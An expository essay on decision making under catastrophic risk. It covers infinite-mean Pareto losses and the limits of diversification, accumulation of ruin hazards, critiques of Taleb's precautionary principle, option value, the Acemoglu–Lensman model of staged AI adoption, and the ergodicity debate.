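The tail parameter α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With a minimum loss of 1 and an α of 1, a loss has a 10 percent chance of exceeding 10, a 1 percent chance of exceeding 100 and a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding 1,000. Losses between 1 and 10 add about 2.3 to the mean. Losses between 10 and 100 are a tenth as common but ten times as large, so they add another 2.3, as does each further tenfold range. The mean is therefore infinite, as it is for any α of 1 or less.

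A rough calculation shows why an α of 1 is the turning point. Suppose an investor divides her money equally among n independent holdings. One holding can push her average loss above a high threshold x by itself only if its loss exceeds nx. If the minimum loss is 1, the probability of this is (nx)^−α. Any of the n holdings could do this, so the total chance is about n × (nx)^−α, which is n^(1−α) times the chance that a single holding's loss exceeds x.

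With a tail index α of 3, a very large average loss is about 10,000 times less likely with a hundred holdings than with one. With an α of 1.5, it is only about ten times less likely, even though the mean loss is finite. With an α of 1, diversification has no benefit, and with an α of 0.5, a very large average loss is about ten times more likely with a hundred holdings than with one.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved a stronger result. If independent losses follow the same Pareto distribution with α of 1 or less, a weighted average of them is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given threshold above the minimum loss. Pooling reduces the investor's share of each loss but exposes her to more losses, and for these distributions the greater frequency outweighs the smaller size.

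### The proof for two losses

The proof is short when α is 1 and there are two losses, Y₁ and Y₂. Each is at least 1 and reaches any level y above that with probability 1/y. The investor holds half of each, so her average loss reaches x when Y₁ + Y₂ is at least 2x.

Suppose first that Y₂ reaches 2x − 1. The average then reaches x whatever happens to Y₁, because Y₁ is at least 1. This has a probability of 1/(2x − 1). If Y₂ falls short of 2x − 1, the average still reaches x whenever Y₁ reaches 2x − 1, because Y₂ is also at least 1. Since the losses are independent, the probability of this is 1/(2x − 1) × (1 − 1/(2x − 1)). Adding the two probabilities gives:

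P(average ≥ x) ≥ (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)²

This is greater than 1/x, the probability for a single loss, whenever x is greater than 1. Multiplying both probabilities by x(2x − 1)² gives 4x² − 3x and 4x² − 4x + 1, and the first exceeds the second by x − 1.

A single loss reaches a threshold of 10 with a probability of 10 percent. The two cases in the proof have a combined probability of 2/19 − 1/361, or 10.2 percent, which is already higher. They omit outcomes in which neither loss reaches 19 but the two add up to more than 20, such as 12 and 9. Including these gives the exact probability for a threshold x, 1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²), which is 11.5 percent when x is 10.

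Chen and colleagues extend the proof to unequal weights, and to more losses by adding one loss at a time. They cover values of α below 1 by expressing such a loss as a convex function of a loss with an α of 1, meaning that the function stretches large values more than small ones. They also show that the result still holds under some forms of negative dependence, in which a large loss on one holding makes large losses on the others less likely.

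The result matters for banks and insurers because their regulators often measure risk by Value-at-Risk, the level that losses exceed with only a given small probability. In this example, a firm that has to cover its losses nine years out of ten needs capital of 10 for a single holding and about 11.4 if it holds half of each of two. A risk-averse investor cannot rank the two portfolios by expected utility, because it is minus infinity for both.

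Most potential catastrophes never happen, so a realistic model also has to allow for years without any loss. The theorem still holds if each loss occurs only when a triggering event does, but diversification can then raise the probability of a large loss only slightly. Suppose each of two plants independently has a 1 percent chance of an accident, and the resulting loss is Pareto with an α of 1. An owner of one plant has a 0.1 percent chance of losing more than 10. If she owns half of each, the chance is 0.10015 percent. With an α of 0.5, the increase is noticeable, from 0.32 to 0.45 percent. For rare accidents, then, an α of 1 mostly means that diversification stops helping, and diversification does real harm only when the tail is heavier.

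In *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of partly diversified portfolios and found that every step towards equal weights makes large totals more likely. When the totals are profits, any investor who prefers more money to less should therefore diversify, whether or not she is risk averse. The researchers suggest this could explain why venture capital firms back so many start-ups. So a theorem about infinite-mean losses is no reason to avoid spreading research money across many projects with huge potential gains.

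### The one-basket theorem

*Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) extends the comparison to losses with different distributions. When the risks differ, it is unclear which single holding to compare with the portfolio, so Vincent selects one at random. Suppose one investor puts 30 percent of her money in the first risk and 70 percent in the second. Another puts all his money in a single risk, choosing the first with a probability of 30 percent and the second with a probability of 70 percent. Under the conditions of Vincent's theorem, the diversified investor is at least as likely as the other to lose more than any given amount.

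The main condition concerns what happens when an investor reduces her stake. If she halves it, the chance of losing more than x must fall by no more than half, for every x. More generally, for a fraction θ:

θ × P(loss > x) ≤ P(θ × loss > x)

This condition must hold for each risk at every combined weight that includes it, except that of the whole portfolio. A Pareto loss with an α of 1 meets the condition because halving the stake halves the chance of exceeding any high threshold. With an α of 2, halving the stake cuts that chance to a quarter, so the condition fails and diversification helps in the usual way. Vincent also proves that any risk that meets the condition has an infinite mean, unless it is always zero.

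An investor can check whether the condition holds for her own weights, even if it fails for other weights. Vincent's example is a Pareto loss (α = 1) rounded down to a whole number. An equal split between two such losses is at least as likely as a single loss to exceed any given threshold. But if she puts 10 percent in one and 90 percent in the other, the chance of losing more than 1.9 is 46 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single loss.

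Vincent also points out that diversification always makes small losses more likely, even when the risks are ordinary. The owner of one house with a 1 percent chance of burning down will probably lose nothing. If she exchanges it for a hundredth of each of a hundred such houses, she has a 63 percent chance of losing something. Most people would make this exchange, because it almost eliminates the chance of losing everything. When losses have infinite means, diversification can make losses of every size more likely.

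These theorems are distinct from tail dependence, and for identically distributed losses they have the opposite implication. If such losses always move together, their average has the same distribution as a single loss. When their mean is infinite, any large average loss is therefore more likely if the losses are independent than if they move together. An investor with such losses should prefer them to share a common cause, whereas someone worried about a shared catastrophe would want the opposite.

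### Why the theorems do not apply literally

Chen and colleagues prove that the theorems also require an infinite mean. For a loss that cannot be negative, the mean is the area under a graph of its chance of exceeding each threshold. If an average of several losses were more likely than a single loss to exceed each threshold, it would have a higher mean. But averaging identically distributed losses leaves the mean unchanged, so this is impossible when the mean is finite.

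A disaster cannot kill more people than are alive or destroy more wealth than exists, so its losses have an upper limit and therefore a finite mean. If deaths in a disaster follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 1 and a minimum of one death, but are capped at 8 billion, the mean is only about 24. Strictly speaking, then, no disaster on Earth meets the conditions of the theorems.

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that the world's total money is finite, but defend the models because they fit the data better in many cases. In the studies they collect, estimates of α range from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and from 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyber losses, and are below 1 for deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics. In bank data on losses from failed processes, fraud and similar causes, six of eight business lines had estimates below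 1, but only two were significantly below it. Statisticians usually base such estimates on the largest losses, which are a small share of the data, so the exact values are uncertain.

An upper limit on deaths makes the mean finite, but that may be little comfort in practice because the mean is hard to estimate from experience. In the capped distribution, about half of the mean of 24 deaths comes from disasters that kill more than 90,000 people, and only one disaster in 90,000 is that large. Someone with records of a few thousand disasters would probably have seen none that large, so her average would be far too low.

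Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, show that diversification can fail even when losses are bounded, provided the range of possible losses is large enough. The required range depends on the number of risks and the heaviness of their tails. They argue that an unbounded model can be a reasonable approximation when an investor has few assets compared with the range of possible losses, and suggest that this may help explain failures in markets for assets with very large potential losses.

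This defence works for large losses but not for total ones. Chen, Hu and colleagues show that when each loss is capped, the more diversified portfolio is guaranteed to be at least as likely to exceed a threshold only up to a point that depends on the cap and the portfolio's weights. By the same reasoning, when an investor compares one holding with n equal shares, that point is the cap divided by n. If the cap is the full value of each holding, an investor with a hundred holdings has this guarantee only for losses of up to 1 percent of her fund.

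The table covers two holdings when α is 1, the minimum loss is 1 and the maximum loss is 100. In the last column, a common cause makes both holdings lose the same amount.

| Average loss | One holding | Two independent holdings | Two holdings with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | 10% | 11.5% | 10% |
| More than 40 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| More than 60 | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| The maximum, 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |

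Splitting the money between two independent holdings makes moderately large losses slightly more likely, as the theorem implies. But it makes total loss a hundred times less likely, because both holdings would have to be wiped out. The chance of total loss depends only on each holding's 1 percent chance of being wiped out, not on the heavy tail, so adding more holdings reduces it further, as with the independent ventures discussed earlier.

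The infinite-mean theorems are least useful for ruin, the case that matters most here, because ruin is a loss at or near the maximum. The argument from common causes and contagion holds even if losses have a firm upper limit and a modest mean, but it does not hold if the failures are separate, even when losses are heavy-tailed.

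## Repeated and irreversible exposure to ruin

The hundred ventures that all relied on one component had a 1 percent chance of ruin. An investor might accept that risk once, but few investors make only one bet, and a company that releases a frontier AI system usually plans to release another. Repetition normally helps because good years offset bad ones, much as independent holdings offset one another, but this works only if the investor survives the bad years.

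### How small hazards accumulate

Mathematicians call ruin an absorbing state, meaning that a process can enter it but cannot leave. Hazard is the probability of ruin from one exposure, given survival so far. Someone who faces n exposures has to survive every one of them, so:

Chance of survival = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

If each exposure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the cumulative chance is about 1 percent after 100 exposures, 9.5 percent after 1,000, and 50 percent after about 6,930. The risk is more alarming when exposures are frequent, because 6,930 exposures take about 19 years at one a day but longer than recorded history at one a year.

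The hazard may also change from one exposure to the next. Suppose the first exposure has a hazard of 1 percent, and each later exposure has half the hazard of the one before. The hazards never add up to more than 2 percent, so the chance of surviving every exposure stays near 98 percent, however many there are.

For a small hazard h, the chance of survival, 1 − h, is close to e^(−h), so the chance of surviving a series of small hazards is close to e^(−S), where S is their sum. Provided no single hazard is 100 percent, the chance of long-run survival stays above zero if the hazards have a finite sum and falls to zero otherwise.

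Hazards can fall and still not meet this condition. If they run 1 percent, a half of 1 percent, a third of 1 percent and so on, their sum grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of ruin reaches 50 percent only after roughly 10³⁰ exposures. Ruin can also be likely when the sum is finite. Hazards of 50 percent, 25 percent, 12.5 percent and so on add up to 100 percent and leave a 29 percent chance of survival. In practice, the size of the sum over the period people care about matters more than whether ruin is certain in the limit.

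Uncertainty about the hazard can also keep the chance of long-run survival above zero. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a technology is harmless and a 20 percent chance that it has a hazard of 5 percent a year. The chance of survival never drops below 80 percent, because a harmless technology never causes a catastrophe. Each safe year makes harmlessness more likely, so the average hazard falls.

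### From accumulation to a ban

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that society should refuse certain risks whatever the benefits. They distinguish local harm, which stays where it happens, from systemic ruin, which spreads and cannot be undone. They argue that repeated exposure to a small chance of ruin ends in ruin, and that the harm from ruin is infinite, so no benefit can outweigh it. They conclude that anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of this kind must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

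The distinction between local and systemic harm is the soundest part of the argument, and it closely matches the earlier one between local and contagious ventures. In their view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis is adequate for small-scale nuclear power because even a meltdown has a limited reach. They consider genetically modified crops different because these cross with wild plants and farmers grow a few varieties over enormous areas.

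The line between local and systemic harm is harder to draw than these examples suggest. The paper exempts antibiotics as long as their use remains local in scale, but its appendix lists treatment-resistant bacteria among their harms, and these bacteria can spread beyond the places where the drugs are used. Taleb and colleagues also play down the need for biologists, arguing that nobody asks a carpenter about the odds at roulette. But a carpenter can tell whether the wheel is tilted, which affects the odds. Probability theory can help people decide what to do about a systemic hazard, but judging whether a crop poses one requires knowledge of the crop.

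They are right that a constant hazard eventually leads to ruin, but it does not follow that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". A single exposure at 1 in 10,000 leaves a 99.99 percent chance of survival. They ignore this because whatever justifies a "one-off" risk will also justify the next. That is a good reason to judge a policy of taking such risks as a whole, but a policy can include a stopping point. Someone who accepts a hundred of these exposures and then stops has about a 1 percent chance of ruin.

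### Why an insurer can survive forever

Taleb and colleagues appeal to the "ruin theorems" from insurance mathematics. The central result of that field is that an insurer can face an endless series of claims and still have a high chance of never going bankrupt, which is more encouraging than they imply.

*Notes on risk theory* (Martin-Löf and Sköllermo, 2011) traces the standard model to the Swedish mathematicians Filip Lundberg and Harald Cramér. An insurer starts with a reserve u and collects premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random times, at an average rate λ and with an average size m. Ruin occurs if the reserve ever falls below zero.

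If premiums only equal expected claims, ruin is certain however large the reserve, except in trivial cases where nothing is random. The average gain is zero, so the reserve rises and falls without any tendency to grow, and eventually it drops below zero. Grigutis, Karbonskis and Šiaulys (2023) give a simplified proof in *Ruin probability for renewal risk models with neutral net profit condition*.

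Insurers therefore charge more than the expected claims. The excess, as a fraction of expected claims, is the loading, θ. For claims with an exponential distribution, whose tail is light, *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) gives the rate at which ruin becomes less likely as the reserve grows, (c − λm)/(mc). In terms of the loading, the chance that the insurer is ever ruined is:

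Chance of ruin = 1/(1 + θ) × e^(−θu/((1 + θ)m))

With an average claim of 1, a loading of 20 percent and a reserve of 20, the chance that the insurer is ever ruined is 1/1.2 × e^(−4/1.2), or about 3 percent. With no reserve, the chance would be 83 percent, and with a reserve of 40 it would be 0.1 percent. Cutting the loading to 10 percent while keeping the reserve at 20 would raise the chance of ruin from 3 to 15 percent.

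The insurer survives because its hazard falls fast enough over time that the sum of the hazards is small. It keeps an average profit of 0.2 per claim, so after a hundred claims its expected reserve is about 40, and the chance of ruin from then on is tiny.

This protection depends on how claim sizes are distributed. *Approximations to ultimate ruin probabilities with a Wienner process perturbation* (2021) notes that the exponential bound on ruin applies to light-tailed claims. If claims follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, doubling a large reserve only about halves the chance of ruin.

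It is hard to find anything that would serve as a reserve against extinction. An insurer's reserve works because each claim uses up only part of it. If one claim in 10,000 takes everything, the insurer has at least an even chance of ruin within about 6,930 claims, whatever premium it charges and however rich it has become.

Two things might partly substitute for the reserve. One is a group of survivors whom the catastrophe cannot reach, such as people on a remote island during a pandemic. The other is knowledge, if each exposure teaches people how to make the next one safer. But an island would not protect anyone from a catastrophe that reaches the whole globe, and knowledge gained from testing one technology may not apply to the next.

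The accumulation argument therefore fails for ordinary repeated losses, which a reserve can absorb, but it holds for a total loss whose probability in each period does not fall over time.

### Infinite cost

Taleb and colleagues need the claim that ruin does infinite harm to rule out even a single small exposure. They measure harm by the amount of destruction and how long it lasts, and they call the harm from ruin infinite because ruin lasts forever. Any probability of ruin above zero then makes the expected harm infinite, which outweighs the possible gains because they take those to be finite.

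If ruin counts as an infinite loss, every option with any chance of ruin is equally bad, because one in a million times infinity is the same as one half times infinity. On this basis, a government choosing between a plan with a 10 percent chance of extinction and one with a 0.001 percent chance would have no reason to prefer the safer plan. Doing nothing also leaves some chance of extinction, from an asteroid for example, so its expected loss is infinite too, and the calculation cannot justify even caution.

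To avoid this, the paper treats some natural risks as "practically of probability zero", since life has survived for three billion years. But such a probability is still above zero, and the paper warns elsewhere that even a probability expected to be zero produces infinities if there is any uncertainty about it.

The step from "permanent" to "infinite" is also doubtful. If humanity would face a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction every year anyway, its expected future is about 1,000 years. So extinction now would destroy about 1,000 years of whatever makes human life valuable, which is an immense but finite loss. And if permanence did make harms infinite, it should do the same for permanent benefits, such as eradicating a disease or developing a technology that prevents some other extinction.

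A defender could drop the multiplication and rank options by their chance of ruin, comparing benefits only to break ties. This rule at least ranks a 0.001 percent chance of ruin as better than a 10 percent chance. But it would also require giving up a cure for cancer to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin, which few people would accept.

The argument is more plausible if the loss from ruin is finite. Suppose an action would bring a benefit of 100 and ruin would mean a loss of 1 million. The expected loss is smaller than the benefit only if the chance of ruin is below 1 in 10,000. If ruin would mean a loss of 1 billion, the chance must be below 1 in 10 million. Small probabilities still matter a lot, and reducing a 10 percent chance of extinction to 1 percent is now worth a great deal.

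The finite version is also compatible with a good point Taleb and colleagues make about scale. They argue that destroying all of a system is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, just as a 10-metre fall does more than ten times the injury of a 1-metre fall. A large finite loss can reflect this. But the finite version cannot support the claim that no benefit would ever be enough to justify risking ruin, and its results depend on estimates of how bad and how likely ruin is, which people disagree about most.

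### Who has to prove what

There are good reasons to place the burden of proof on those who propose a dangerous action. They usually know the most about it and stand to gain from it, so it seems fair that they pay for the testing. Waiting for evidence of harm is also a poor policy when the first clear evidence would be the catastrophe itself.

A demand for near-certainty is much harder to meet, at least with a safety record. Someone who faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin per exposure has about a 5 percent chance of surviving 30,000 exposures, so it takes about 30,000 safe exposures to reject a risk that large with 95 percent confidence. Anyone who did face that risk would probably be ruined before completing the record. Taleb and colleagues make a related point with Russian roulette, where surviving one round does not show that the next is safe. Near-certainty would have to come from understanding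 how harm spreads, for example by showing that a barrier will contain it.

The rule does not apply to crossing the road, because a pedestrian's death does not cause other pedestrians to die and everyone's life is limited anyway. This is the paper's answer, and a good one, to the common objection that such a strict rule would stop people from crossing. People can go on innovating by trial and error as long as each error remains local.

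The paper is less convincing on the consequences of refusing modified crops. Supporters say the crops could reduce hunger, and Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They make other arguments about hunger, such as how much American corn goes into fuel, but the comparison works only if refusing to play is safe. A patient with a fatal illness may sensibly accept a dangerous operation. If refusing the crops also carries a chance of ruin, those who recommend refusal bear a burden of proof too.

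### The value of waiting

Irreversibility also matters when losses are finite, because it can remove the chance to learn from them. An investor who loses a third of her fund can sell the holdings that failed, change the weights of the rest and avoid the same mistake next time, whereas after extinction nobody is left to learn from what happened.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate article the same year, worked out what this implies for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. If someone can learn more before taking an irreversible step, keeping the choice open has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. According to the OECD, this option value requires an uncertain outcome, an irreversible action and a chance to learn.

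Suppose a technology will bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. There is a 2 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case deploying it causes a loss of 500. Waiting one period reveals which is true. The values of the two choices are:

Deploy now: 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 500 = 9.6

Wait: 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 = 9.8

Waiting gives up the first period's benefit, worth 9.8 on average, but avoids an expected loss of 10, so it is better by 0.2. The decision maker here cares only about the average. As Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the argument does not require risk aversion.

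An analyst who overlooked learning would reach the opposite answer, because she would assume that waiting brings no new information before the second-period decision. Deployment would then be worth 0.98 × 10 − 10 = −0.2, so she would value waiting at zero and recommend deploying now.

Economists measure option value in two ways, which give very different results in this example. For someone who has already decided to wait, the information raises the value of waiting from zero to 9.8. For someone who could still deploy at once, the freedom to wait and learn adds only 0.2 to the value of doing so. Fisher argues that the two measures are equivalent, but his proof cancels terms that are equal only if the person would hold back in the first period with or without the prospect of learning. In this example, the person would deploy at once without that prospect.

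The distinction matters because waiting can be the worse choice even when the option value is positive. If the loss in the example were 480, deploying now would be worth 10 and waiting 9.8, although the information would still be worth 9.6 to someone who waited. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, made the same point against a critic who had confused the value of information with the net benefit of preserving the land. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Irreversibility lowers the action's net benefit, which still has to be weighed against everything else.

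### When waiting teaches nothing

In the example, waiting is better by only 0.2, so any larger loss from delay reverses the result. If delay reduces the value of waiting by 0.5, waiting is worth 9.3 and immediate deployment is worth 9.6. A rival might take the market during the delay, or patients might die before a treatment arrives, which would make delay as irreversible for them as deployment.

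The result also reverses if people can learn about the danger only by deploying the technology. Waiting then has no value, because the second period begins with the same uncertainty as the first. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for at least some development. Their example is oil off the Californian coast, where companies have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. They contrast it with the medicinal value of wild plants, which biologists can study without clearing the land. They think environmental decisions are more typically like the plant case, but call this an empirical question.

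The amount of deployment necessary and the damage a limited trial could do also matter. Suppose the developer can first deploy at a tenth of full scale, gaining 1 in the first period if the technology is safe, and then deploy fully in the second period if the trial goes well. The table compares the developer's choices. A trial can lose 50 if the harm is contained and the full 500 if it is not.

| Choice | Waiting reveals the danger, harm contained | Only deployment reveals it, harm contained | Only deployment reveals it, harm uncontained |
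|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully now | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Deploy a tenth first | 9.78 | 9.78 | 0.78 |
| Wait | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |

When its harm can be contained, a trial is almost as good as waiting for free information and far better than waiting for information that never comes. But a trial with uncontained harm carries the whole risk for only a tenth of the first period's benefit. Staged deployment is therefore attractive for local harms but offers little protection against a fault that can spread from a single installation.

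In the last column, full deployment is best because a loss of 500 is modest compared with the benefits. With a loss of 5,000, full deployment would be worth −80.4 and the trial −89.2, so the best choice would be not to deploy, unless someone found another way to learn.

### How fast to adopt a transformative technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI, which can spread through the whole economy. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If this happens, some sectors can switch back to the old technology, but others cannot and keep suffering the damage.

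A planner who cares only about the expected total should move a sector to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss depends on the current probability of a disaster, the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the damage it would then suffer. As years pass without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming, so the optimal policy is to begin with the least dangerous sectors and add others over time.

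For a numerical example, they put the initial probability of a disaster at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. A disaster, if there is to be one, arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the planner discounts the future at 4 percent. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Working through their formula gives the path in between:

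| Year | Remaining probability of a disaster | Sectors adopting, 2.6% growth | Sectors adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly in the model. Damages are proportional to the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement makes a disaster do more harm every year. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a few years of delay gives up relatively little of it. When damages are smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

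The size of the effect depends heavily on the discount rate. A permanent stream of damages that grows with the technology has a present value proportional to 1/(discount rate − growth rate). That factor is about 71 at a growth rate of 2.6 percent and 500 at 3.8 percent. Much of the extra caution in the second case comes from choosing a growth rate just below the discount rate, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the effect than for predicting its timing.

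Firms in the model adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that greatly harms society, such as spreading disinformation, can be profitable for the company responsible. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems. If that is impractical, a regulator could bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen far enough.

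The case for slow adoption depends on how society learns about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that information about a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, even if none do. They defend this as a simplification because people can recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread, but they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk. Gans shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if regulators instead learn about harms mainly from real-world use, this generally favours faster adoption, because problems come to light sooner and regulators can react.

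Gans's argument is strong for harms that people can notice and correct, such as biased hiring software or a wave of fraud. It requires that someone can react after the harm appears. Safety researchers can also learn a lot about an AI system from laboratory tests without releasing it, although such tests may miss faults that emerge only when millions of people use a system or many systems interact.

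In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, output continues after a disaster and half of the affected sectors return to the old technology, so the disaster is not ruin either. If none of those sectors could switch back, the formula would delay full adoption by about ten years in the slower-growth case. The model subtracts damages from continuing output, so it cannot represent extinction, which would end output altogether. Acemoglu and Lensman note that in that case risk aversion, which their model leaves out, has a large effect on the answer.

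## The ergodicity argument and its critics

A series of bets can impoverish someone even if no single round could ruin her. In *Ergodicity Economics*, the physicist Ole Peters introduces the problem with a coin game. The bettor's wealth rises by 50 percent on each head and falls by 40 percent on each tail. One toss has an expected value of 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05 times her wealth, so it looks like a good bet. But a head and a tail, in either order, leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what she had. If the two come up equally often, she loses about 5 percent a round.

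The ensemble average is the average outcome across many parallel bettors at one moment, and in this game it grows by 5 percent a round. The time average is the average growth one bettor experiences over a long run of bets, and here it is about −5 percent a round. A process is ergodic when following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking across many cases at once. According to *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024), many statistical methods assume ergodicity, but real-world systems are rarely ergodic.

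In *Ergodicity economics*, Collins uses the example of a bettor who starts with $100 and plays 100 tosses. The mean outcome is $100 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about $13,150. The median outcome, with 50 heads, is $100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 52 cents. About 14 percent of bettors finish ahead, and about 1 percent do as well as the mean. More than half of the mean comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which happen about once in 62,000 attempts.

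The bettor's mistake in this game is to stake all her wealth on every round. No single round is ruinous, because she keeps at least 60 percent of her wealth each time and could recover with enough heads.

### Betting less and sharing more

The Kelly criterion, which the engineer John Kelly published in 1956, tells a bettor to stake the fraction of her wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth after the bet. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the average change in the logarithm is also her long-run growth rate. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth on each toss:

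Growth rate = 0.5 × ln(1 + 0.5f) + 0.5 × ln(1 − 0.4f)

This is highest when f is 0.25. If she stakes more than half, her wealth shrinks in the long run.

| Share of wealth staked | Mean after 100 tosses | Median after 100 tosses | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 69% |
| 50% | 11.8 times | 1 time | 46% |
| 100% | 131 times | 0.005 times | 14% |

Bettors can also make their wealth grow faster by pooling it. Suppose three of them each stake everything on a separate coin toss, then combine their money after each round and divide it equally. Their joint wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if all three toss heads, by 1.2 with two heads, by 0.9 with one and by 0.6 with none. The probabilities are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and the weighted average of the logarithms gives growth of about 1.6 percent a round, whereas the wealth of a bettor playing alone would tend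 to shrink over time.

| Bettors sharing | Long-run growth, separate coins | Stake after 100 rounds at that rate | Long-run growth, one shared coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% | 0.005 times | −5.1% |
| 2 | −0.2% | 0.8 times | −5.1% |
| 3 | +1.6% | 4.8 times | −5.1% |
| 10 | +4.0% | 51 times | −5.1% |
| No limit | +5.0% | 131 times | −5.1% |

The players have to share after every round. If they each play alone for 100 rounds and pool only at the end, most groups will have very little left to divide.

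Sharing does not change the expected value of a round. It reduces the fluctuations that keep each bettor's growth below the ensemble average. *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (2015) proposes this as a reason why living things cooperate, with the evolution of multicellular organisms as its main example. In a similar model with continuous random growth, *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) shows that the fluctuations shrink in proportion to the square root of the number sharing. If m is the expected growth rate, s is the volatility and N is the number of bettors, then:

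Long-run growth = m − s²/(2N)

With m at 5 percent and s at 45 percent, this gives −5.1 percent for one bettor and +1.6 percent for three, as in the coin game. The formula assumes that the bettors' results are independent. If they have a correlation of ρ, 1/N becomes ρ + (1 − ρ)/N, so sharing can reduce the variance only to a floor, as with a diversified portfolio. With a correlation of 0.5, growth stays just below zero even when very many people share.

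When all the bettors depend on one coin, they lose together, so pooling their money doesn't help. A catastrophe that reaches everyone puts the whole world in this position. People could redistribute what they own beforehand, but there is no second world with independent risks to make up their losses. Even if there were, it could not make up for the deaths. Sharing works in the coin game because the bettors lose only money, which other bettors' money can replace.

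### Growth over time as the test of a bet

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, built a theory of choice on the gap between the two averages. They argue that an expected value is meaningful to a decision maker in only two situations. In the first, she belongs to a large group that shares its resources, so the group receives the average. In the second, the quantity is ergodic, which they define to mean that its expected value stays constant over time and its long-run average converges to that value with probability one. They set the first situation aside because decision theory is about individuals.

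They find an ergodic quantity by asking how the gamble repeats. If each round adds or subtracts an amount that does not depend on current wealth, the change in wealth is ergodic, and the bettor should maximize its expected value, a rule they call Huygens' criterion. If each round multiplies wealth, as in the coin game, the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic, and she should maximize the expected value of that change. They call this rule Laplace's criterion, and it leads to the same bets as Kelly's. She does not need a utility function in either case. In their view, Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in the eighteenth century that people value money by its logarithm, had attributed to psychology what follows from how wealth grows.

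They therefore propose defining rationality as maximizing the time-average growth of wealth. They also criticize a textbook passage by Chernoff and Moses that recommends repeating any game with a favourable expected value. This criticism is correct if the bettor must stake everything each time, as the coin game shows.

Peters made a broader claim in a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, which the press account *This 'fix' for economic theory changes everything from gambles to Ponzi schemes* (2019) described as an attempt to correct a foundational mistake in economics. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) quotes the article's charge that expected utility theory and its descendants "make an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Peters thought this error had led economists to explain behaviour by differences in psychology when differences in circumstances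 might explain it better.

### The economists' reply

Doctor and colleagues answer that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity or time. The theory applies to a single decision that one person makes once. It does not require parallel bettors, because nobody has to receive the average it calculates. Someone packing an umbrella can consider a storm that may never come without believing that it comes in another universe. The classic justifications of the theory, by Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage, do not use averages over people or time either.

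They are right about this, and the coin game is not a counterexample to the theory. A bettor who values wealth by its square root, like the trustee in the earlier example, would narrowly decline to stake everything on a toss, because the bet's expected value to them is 0.5 × √1.5 + 0.5 × √0.6 ≈ 0.9997, slightly less than the value of 1 from not betting. Peters and Gell-Mann's argument counts against maximizing expected wealth, but economists gave up that rule as a general account of choice long ago.

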